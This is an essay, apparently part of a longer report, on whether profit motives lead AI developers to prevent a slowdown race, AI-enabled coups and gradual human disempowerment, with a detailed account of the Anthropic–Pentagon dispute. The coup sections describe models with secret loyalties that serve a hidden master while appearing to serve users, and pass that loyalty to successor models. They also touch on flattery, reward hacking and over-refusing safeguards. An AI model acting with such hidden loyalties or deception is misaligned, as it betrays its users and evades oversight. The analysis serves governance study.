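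In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers, who might get worse models for their money. Public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that the companies agreed to one, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage even frank discussion of it.

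AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but suggests a way to organise talks about safety.

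The critics have a point, because a slowdown could be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a new model mainly to stop customers from switching to the other. If both skip it, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who have to use last year's model. In the payoff table, part of each company's payoff of 3 when both slow could come from such savings rather than from a lower risk of disaster. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

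One reply is that safety cooperation may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this position to its contributors, on the grounds that existing law can already recognise genuine and narrow cooperation. Developers could probably share methods for detecting deception under existing law. An agreement to limit the speed of research would be harder to defend because it directly restricts competition.

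Another reply is that the government could set the limit itself, as the November principles propose. Companies would then not need to agree with one another. They might still lobby for a limit that suits them, so its design matters. A rule that restricted the use of new models to build their successors, but left companies free to compete on price and products, would be of little use to a cartel. It would be more suspicious if companies asked for limits on sales or on how many firms could train large models.

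Even an honest pact among developers would remove only part of the motive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that motive into impatience for profits, disregard for the risk to others, and the desire to win the contest. A pact would remove much of the contest and make developers consider the risk to each other, but they would still be impatient for profits and have too little reason to consider people outside the industry.

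### Lost benefits and China

Some people think slowing down would be a mistake even if every company could agree to it. Advanced AI might cure diseases, and with a delay, more people would die before the cures arrived. Amodei takes this argument seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths.

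That is a terrible loss, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify it. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.075 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether delay reduces the risk at all. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

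Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a year or two is far too little time. He expects that getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

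Competition with China is also the most common argument against slowing down at all. If American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, the most powerful AI might belong to an authoritarian state, and open-weight Chinese models are already closing the gap. President Trump expressed the same view: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Amodei agrees that democracies should stay ahead but argues that they can restrict China's access to advanced chips. He also argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

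An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, disputes that the AI race has a finish line, arguing that competitors quickly copy advances, so racing ahead often speeds them up. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, at least to the extent that Chinese developers rely on American discoveries. Those developers would still catch up, because following is easier than leading, so the time available for a slowdown without China's agreement can't be much longer than the American lead. The two governments had at least begun to talk by the autumn, when the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

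## Would a developer guard against a seizure of power?

People who want democracies to win the AI race often worry about what an authoritarian government would do with obedient AI, but a small group inside a democracy could misuse it too. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of many human supporters. Operator alignment doesn't prevent such a coup, because its planners are the operators. It may even help them, because they need AI that obeys them.

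Coups are hard partly because they take so many people. Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. A leader who replaces the officers with 200 copies of one obedient model faces much better odds, because if one copy would go along with the plot, the others almost certainly would too.

Better alignment also makes long plans more likely to work, because a low rate of lapses matters most in tasks with hundreds of steps. This applies to seizing power as much as to carrying out an audit.

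### Could solving alignment concentrate power?

Some people think concentration of power is a more likely danger than misalignment because it needs fewer things to go wrong. Misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe only if it has the wrong goals, enough power to act on them and some way of resisting correction. Power can become concentrated even if AI works as intended, as long as it gives the people who control it a big advantage that grows faster than voters, courts and regulators can respond. On this view, solving alignment could make things worse, because a leader can do more with AI that reliably obeys.

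The argument seems right about operator alignment. But a developer that could make a model reliably follow orders could probably also make it reliably refuse to help overthrow a government. If alignment were solved, the outcome would depend on who got to decide whether to build in that refusal, and on what they wanted.

Failing to solve alignment wouldn't be much protection against a coup either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader might stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lose power to the AI. Obvious misalignment would deter a plotter, but developers are already removing obvious faults because customers complain about them.

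### AI that obeys one leader

In their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking could make a coup easier. They describe three ways this could happen, and the first is through AI that openly obeys one leader.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that answer to one person could replace them. That person might not need a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power deploys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict.

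Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in the documents that describe how a model should behave. They also recommend that governments divide control of military AI among several officials, so that nobody commands enough of it to take over.

Most customers would lose little from a model that refuses to help with a coup, because they would never ask it to. Reliable enforcement is more expensive because some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security research, so a cautious model would refuse some legitimate work. If a safeguard wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, a developer handling a billion requests a week would annoy customers about a million times a week, perhaps without stopping any plots. In another of the report's scenarios, managers overrule engineers who want to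 add ethical constraints to a company's internal AI, because the constraints would reduce productivity.

A developer would also have to sell the restriction to the person it restricts. A president who wants military AI to put presidential orders first won't pay extra for a model that might refuse those orders.

### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely serve an executive at a leading developer. When they wrote in April 2025, giving a prominent model such a loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work that other employees might have noticed. Once AI does the developer's research, an executive could order it to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could do the same to its successors, and eventually one of them could be running weapons for the military.

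Buyers have a good reason to pay for protection against a seizure of power. No government wants an army that secretly answers to a chief executive, and no bank wants a model that might act against the bank's clients. Large buyers can also demand inspections that ordinary consumers can't. The US Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

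But a buyer can't see a secret loyalty in ordinary use, so an audit is worth paying for only if the buyer believes it works. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and records as well. They also want security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with their company's models. A developer would have to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets, and auditors with weaker AI than the developer's might still miss the loyalty. Companies will be tempted to offer a cheaper audit of the finished model alone if that satisfies customers.

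A government will also pay more readily to check its AI for some loyalties than for others. It has strong reason to check that the AI doesn't serve the vendor, but its leaders have much less reason to check that the AI wouldn't serve them personally.

### AI that nobody else has

If only a few executives or officials could use the best AI, they might have it design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign. Developers already use new models internally for months before selling them. If AI speeds up its own development, those months could give a developer a very large lead.

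Davidson and colleagues propose sharing general planning and reasoning abilities widely, ideally with the public. Where that would be too dangerous, they propose still giving access to many people inside the company, its auditors and several branches of government. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do much of this, since they make money by selling their models. This is probably the best protection against a coup that the market provides.

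It works less well for the abilities that would be most useful in a coup. A developer can't responsibly sell the best hacking tools to everyone, and a model that can do AI research may be worth more if its developer keeps it. For example, a developer interested only in profit would delay releasing such a model by three months if the earlier release would bring in $5 billion but help rivals improve their own products and take $8 billion of later sales.

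Anthropic took a middle course with Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the court's order, the company briefed officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company had access, and later let government partners use the model. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill in return, which it needed because it was suing the government at the time.

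### Who would pay to restrain the people in charge?

Shareholders have a lot to lose from a coup by a company's own executives. If a coup would make the shares of a $1.5 trillion company worthless and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, shareholders would gain from spending up to $150 million on measures such as auditing to eliminate that chance.

But executives decide what the company spends, and they are the people an audit would restrain. Honest executives know that they aren't planning a coup, so the audit looks like a waste of money, and dishonest ones have a stronger reason to refuse. Shareholders can't always overrule them. (At Anthropic, for example, the founders control most of the votes.)

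Employees don't want a coup either, and for now an executive would probably need their help, or at least their silence, to carry one out. As AI takes over more of the research, employees will have less influence and it will become easier to give an AI a secret loyalty. A company that relies on its engineers to expose a plot could therefore lose that protection without deciding to.

Davidson and colleagues are somewhat hopeful about the leaders themselves. Nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support rules that would stop everyone. An executive who would resist an audit of only their own company might accept one if rivals were audited too. They also expect that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent most attempts. This reasoning is fairly persuasive while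 several companies are closely matched, but a leader who was clearly ahead would have much less reason to accept it.

Governments complicate this question because they are customers as well as regulators. If a developer refuses to let a state use its model in certain ways, the state can buy from someone else and can also punish the developer.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both uses would help a leader who wanted to rule without public support, though the dispute wasn't about a coup.

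The two sides had worked together well until then. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this prohibition and couldn't see what the military did with the model.

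In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

The Pentagon was negotiating with three other developers at the same time. An official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that one had accepted the Pentagon's terms and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that another senior official promised to make sure Anthropic would "pay a price".

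On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had usually reserved for foreign companies such as China's Huawei. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

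On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. This threatened far more than the $200 million agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in Anthropic and also supplied the military.

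OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Google and xAI also moved to take on classified work, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. In a memo to staff that a news site later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking over his customer. But some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

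### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military procurement law, first enacted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
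| Main ruling | August 27: the government acted illegally | September 25: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |

In March, Judge Rita Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In August, she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his authority.

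Lin pointed out that the Pentagon hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. But the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Within weeks, agencies were also exploring uses of Mythos.

The Washington court deferred more to the Pentagon's judgement. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent, so what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, fears the ruling lets the Pentagon blacklist contractors over ordinary licence terms. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply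 chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, warning that other companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The judges hadn't decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal against Lin's August decision, which was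 still in effect in late September. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the much wider ban.

### What did the refusal cost?

The $200 million agreement turned out to be small for Anthropic, which took in that much about every 26 hours at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban worried it far more. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Semafor reported that in public the company insisted the designation would have little effect on its business. The two statements aren't quite contradictory, since Anthropic believed that the designation legally affected much less business than Hegseth claimed. But it had a reason to emphasise the harm in court and reassure its customers.

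The observed losses are much smaller than the feared ones. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, though the court's order doesn't include how many left. Some defence contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude before Lin intervened.

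Anthropic also gained attention, and perhaps some customers. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the top free iPhone app in the United States, according to Lightsource. Free downloads don't necessarily bring in revenue, and Claude still trailed far behind ChatGPT in Zou's June survey. But the ranking suggests that a public refusal can attract consumers even as it frightens contractors.

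Losing the Pentagon as a customer didn't stop Anthropic from growing. Its revenue rose quickly in the third quarter, when the designation under the 2018 law was in force, though nobody can say how fast it would have grown otherwise. Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitude could reduce revenue, disrupt the business and damage its reputation (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

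Refusing a government may still lose a developer a lot of business. Lin blocked the widest ban after four weeks, so we don't know how many customers would have left if it had stayed in force. A smaller or slower-growing company might not have survived even those four weeks. On the other hand, Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, so a developer that refused quietly might have lost only the contract.

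The dispute also doesn't settle whether Anthropic refused for commercial reasons. Avoiding a fatal mistake by an unreliable weapon is an ordinary business concern. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and it held out when the potential losses were far larger than the contract. Conviction seems the likelier explanation, though the company may also have been protecting its reputation with recruits. (Some of its engineers were already uneasy about working with the Pentagon, according to Axios.)

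We can learn more about the market from how the other developers behaved. The Pentagon found a replacement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal did little to stop it from getting AI on terms it liked. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models. But each developer had a reason to drop the limits, because the first to do so would win the contract. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contract terms would be a durable safeguard because a government can't change them by itself, but in this case the government could switch suppliers.

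### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful military operations its product may support. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's decisions, which he said belonged to the president and the American people. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael had asked Amodei in December about a missile attack on the United States that Claude could help to stop, and was outraged by the answer. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave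 too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

This has some merit. Voters can't remove Amodei, and Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup. A chief executive who could switch off an army's AI during a war would have a dangerous amount of power. The Pentagon also raised this possibility, and argued that models are so "enormous and opaque" that it can't inspect them as it would hardware.

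But Anthropic had no such switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If opacity is the problem, the Pentagon has as much reason to worry about secret loyalties in the models that replaced Claude. It could reduce that risk by paying for better audits and buying from several developers. Punishing a developer that stated its limits openly doesn't reveal hidden loyalties, and it may teach other companies to keep quiet about their objections.

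The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, supported Anthropic in court but doesn't think companies should set these limits either. EFF (2026) objects to a few powerful people at the military and an AI company deciding in private how far the government may spy on Americans. It wants Congress to protect privacy by law, so that the public doesn't depend on "the whims of private companies".

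A law would also remove much of the commercial penalty for refusing. If Congress prohibited the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and a developer that refused to allow it wouldn't lose the contract to a more willing competitor. A law would help less against a coup, which is already illegal. To stop a coup, the AI itself might have to refuse an order that a president or general insisted was lawful, but the Pentagon spent 2026 trying to buy AI with fewer grounds for refusal.

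## Does anyone profit from preventing gradual disempowerment?

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps, no AI plots against anyone, and every model does what its operator wants. They think people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and might even go extinct.

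### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, with some terrible exceptions. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. Even a ruler who cares about nobody needs soldiers and taxpayers, and so must keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. We tend to underestimate how much being needed protects us, because we have always been needed.

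Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other jobs to move to. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe.

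Governments need people's taxes. Suppose a government raises $800 billion a year from taxes on wages. If it saved $50 billion by neglecting schools and hospitals, and wages then fell by 10 percent, it would lose $80 billion in taxes, so even a government that cared only about revenue would keep funding them. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes brought in only $100 billion, the same neglect would still save $50 billion but lose only $10 billion in taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, for example during a coup.

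Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI could keep such ideas spreading without those followers. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Even other companies' models can now take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and developers usually train it out of the models they sell, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it so easily.

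Replacing people with AI can be a sound choice for whoever makes it. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day, and one person can properly check 50. Checking them all takes 200 people, who cost $16 million a year at $80,000 each. A competitor that trusts its AI avoids this cost and can charge less. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, the competitor's customers also get better decisions. The insurer that keeps its reviewers may go out of business, even though neither company chose to reduce human influence over the economy. Governments that fear falling behind other countries face similar pressure, as do individuals who find an AI companion more patient than the people they know.

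### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as well as protect them. The state might protect people from the economy, and public opinion might protect them from both. But industries can also influence the state and public opinion. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking.

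| | What people supply now | What they could lose if AI supplies it | How the loss could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Income and bargaining power | Companies that own AI have more money for lobbying and persuasion |
| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | The government's need for their cooperation | Officials favour the AI companies that fund the state and control what citizens hear |
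| Culture | Ideas and an audience | The limits on harmful ideas | Voters and customers accept changes that weaken them further |

Remedies can also move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money to live on, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government protects people from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read.

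Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people are rich but have little say, from a severe one, in which they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while labour's share falls from 60 to 5 percent. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, while owners' income rises from 40 to 950. An extra tax of about 1 percent on owners' income would replace the lost wages, though higher land and energy prices could reduce what that money buys. There would be enough money to support everyone, so the outcome would depend on whether people who no longer worked could still get such a tax passed.

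### Replacing people is the product

Gradual disempowerment is probably the hardest case for commercial incentives. Customers dislike reward hacking and can't see hidden goals, but they often buy AI in order to replace staff. The accounting firm pays extra for an honest agent because it no longer needs a clerk to check the accounts. Better operator alignment therefore makes it easier to replace people. Measures that keep people doing work that AI could do reduce sales, so in the earlier notation, *R*′(*s*) is likely to be negative for them.

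The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" was worth more than $30 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*). A total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn each year if it captured its whole market, not a sales forecast. Anthropic based the estimate on all the work that AI models could complete, according to The Standard's *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion*. The investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

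The figure is about as large as the US economy. If labour gets 60 percent of US GDP, American workers earn roughly $20 trillion in total, so Anthropic must also be counting work in other countries or work that nobody does yet. The analyst Fred Hickey called the estimate "nonsense", and companies preparing to sell shares often make such claims. Uber, for example, put its market at $6 trillion in 2019. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, about three times its recent rate but less than 1 percent of $30 trillion.

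Even so, the estimate shows where the company expects its growth to come from. One percent of the estimated amount would be $300 billion a year, over four times Anthropic's recent revenue. Brunicki expects cheaper open-source systems to compete for this money, so developers might not keep much of it. That competition wouldn't save many jobs, since a cheaper replacement is even more attractive to employers.

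AI developers can make money by making workers more productive as well as by replacing them. Amodei says Anthropic always tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have. A customer that grows may well buy more AI than one that only cuts costs, so this could be good business as well as good public relations. But once the AI can do the whole job, the customer decides whether to keep the staff.

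No individual can buy much protection either. Suppose replacing a worker saves an employer $60,000 a year, while the loss of human influence does $100,000 of harm, spread over 300 million people. Each person loses about a thirtieth of a cent. The employer bears almost none of the harm, and a shopper who pays extra for something made by people gets almost none of the benefit. Courts can't easily help, because replacing a worker is usually legal and no single replacement causes a loss that anyone could prove.

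### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

When Kulveit and colleagues published their argument, some readers on AI safety forums doubted that people would lose control if each AI really did what its operator wanted. They argued that most shareholders have little idea what their companies do, but the companies still largely work for them. If AI ran the companies, people would still own the shares and could spend the profits however they liked. The sceptics asked how these owners would lose their purchasing power.

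One of the paper's authors replied that even chief executives often don't understand much of what happens in their companies, and expected the problem to start with legal rights for AI. If AI systems could own property, profits would no longer have to go to a person. The sceptics seem right that ownership protects people strongly while only people can own things. But it protects them in proportion to what they own, which for many workers is very little.

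Another protection is the vote. If people were going hungry while AI-run companies built monuments to themselves, a politician who promised to stop it should win easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. Voters might also get most of their news through AI. The sceptics doubt that such news could fool nearly everybody, and they are probably right about something as obvious as hunger. But voters might be much slower to object to losing influence if their incomes were rising.

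A third protection is that people with aligned AI could ask it where current trends are leading and what they could do about them, including how to cooperate with others. On this view, if someone still ended up destitute or dead, their AI can't have been aligned, because they evidently didn't get what they wanted.

People's wishes conflict. Someone may want a good future but also want not to think about it, or not to question a cherished belief. An AI can obey those wishes and still leave its user badly off. An adviser that pushed people towards wiser choices might protect them better, but its developer would have to decide what was wise and then find customers for it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to flattering replies, which suggests that such an adviser would be hard to sell.

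Good advice could still prevent a complete loss of control. If only 1 percent of people followed it, human influence over the distant future might shrink a hundredfold, but those people could keep what was left. People may disagree about whether that counts as a success.

### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

Many of the sceptics accept that AI could do great damage to democracy but expect power to end up with a few people rather than with no one. They want a concrete story in which each step is plausible and even shareholders and dictators lose power. This is a fair demand, and the paper doesn't really meet it. It describes pressures in detail but offers few historical cases beyond the rentier states, which still have human rulers.

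One participant in the debate guessed that there was about a 40 percent chance of either gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power that ended democracy and, assuming that developers take precautions, about a 10 percent chance of a takeover by scheming AI. The paper's author thought gradual disempowerment could make a takeover more likely.

Whether anyone profits from preventing gradual disempowerment depends partly on whether a few people stay in charge, though this may not matter much to most people. If power goes to a few owners, the shareholders of AI companies could be among them, and they would have a financial reason to let it happen. If everyone loses power, the shareholders do too, which gives them some reason to prevent it.

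Shareholders have only a weak financial reason to prevent a loss that is far away. Suppose they would lose a $1.5 trillion company in 30 years, and they can earn 15 percent a year on their money. The loss is worth about $23 billion to them today. If restraint by the company lowered the chance of that loss by one percentage point, it would be worth about $230 million to them. Even one percentage point is a generous estimate, because competitors would still sell customers the same kind of AI.

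### What developers propose

Developers have proposed ways to help displaced workers. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and recommended three kinds of policy:

- Governments should track job losses from AI more closely, using data that companies don't have.
- They should slow those losses with wage insurance, tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants and help in matching workers to jobs.
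- If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, they should support people's incomes over the long term, perhaps with a universal basic income paid for by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Another option is to give everybody a capital account.

Wage insurance pays people part of what they lose when they have to take a worse job. Someone whose pay falls from $80,000 a year to $50,000 might get half the difference, or $15,000. The tax breaks are harder to scale up, because an employer will keep a worker for a tax break only if it is worth more than the gain from replacing them. If that gain is $60,000 a year, protecting 10 million jobs would cost $600 billion a year. Amodei accepts that such policies would be costly and inefficient but expects productivity gains to offset this.

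Anthropic published a policy framework on displacement alongside the essay and said it would back its proposals with substantial money, without naming a sum. It also publishes an index of how people use Claude at work. The company would have to pay some of the taxes Amodei suggests, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But it has a commercial reason to support displaced workers, because angry voters could restrict its business. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for economic fears about AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

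Profit can therefore give developers a reason to soften the effects of replacing people, and even to ask for taxes to fund this, but not necessarily a reason to keep people influential. Kulveit and colleagues worry about remedies like income support because they would leave people dependent on the state. Capital accounts seem better suited, because they would give people who now own little a share in AI-run companies. A government could still confiscate the accounts, but it would have to take property from almost every voter.

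Besides jobs, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop gradual disempowerment.

OpenAI's small Strategic Futures team studies how a free society could preserve individual rights and agency. It launched its blog in August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). Dean Ball, who heads the team, said in an October lecture that much of the industry silently expects AI to take over the running of companies and governments. He called this a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a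 conversation with someone building AI at a large developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but saw no alternative. People who think AI rule is inevitable have little reason to spend their employer's money on preventing it.

### The November dispute

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values they derived from people. But he also said there would be many cases where people should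 stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Leaders of other companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. Castro reported that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he, too, called it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern. But he distinguished governing from completing a task, and his view was "mixed" on AI doing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also thought some deployments might need to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to job losses. Axios, which published Mills' report, stood by it.

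Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single decision but may not hold across thousands. Suppose a city lets AI assess benefit claims, then schedule inspections, then draft the budget. Officials could defend each step as completing a task, and voters would still elect the mayor. But if nobody at city hall could do the work any more, or tell whether the AI was doing it well, the mayor might have little choice but to sign what it produced, even though nobody had decided to let AI govern. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the state in this way.

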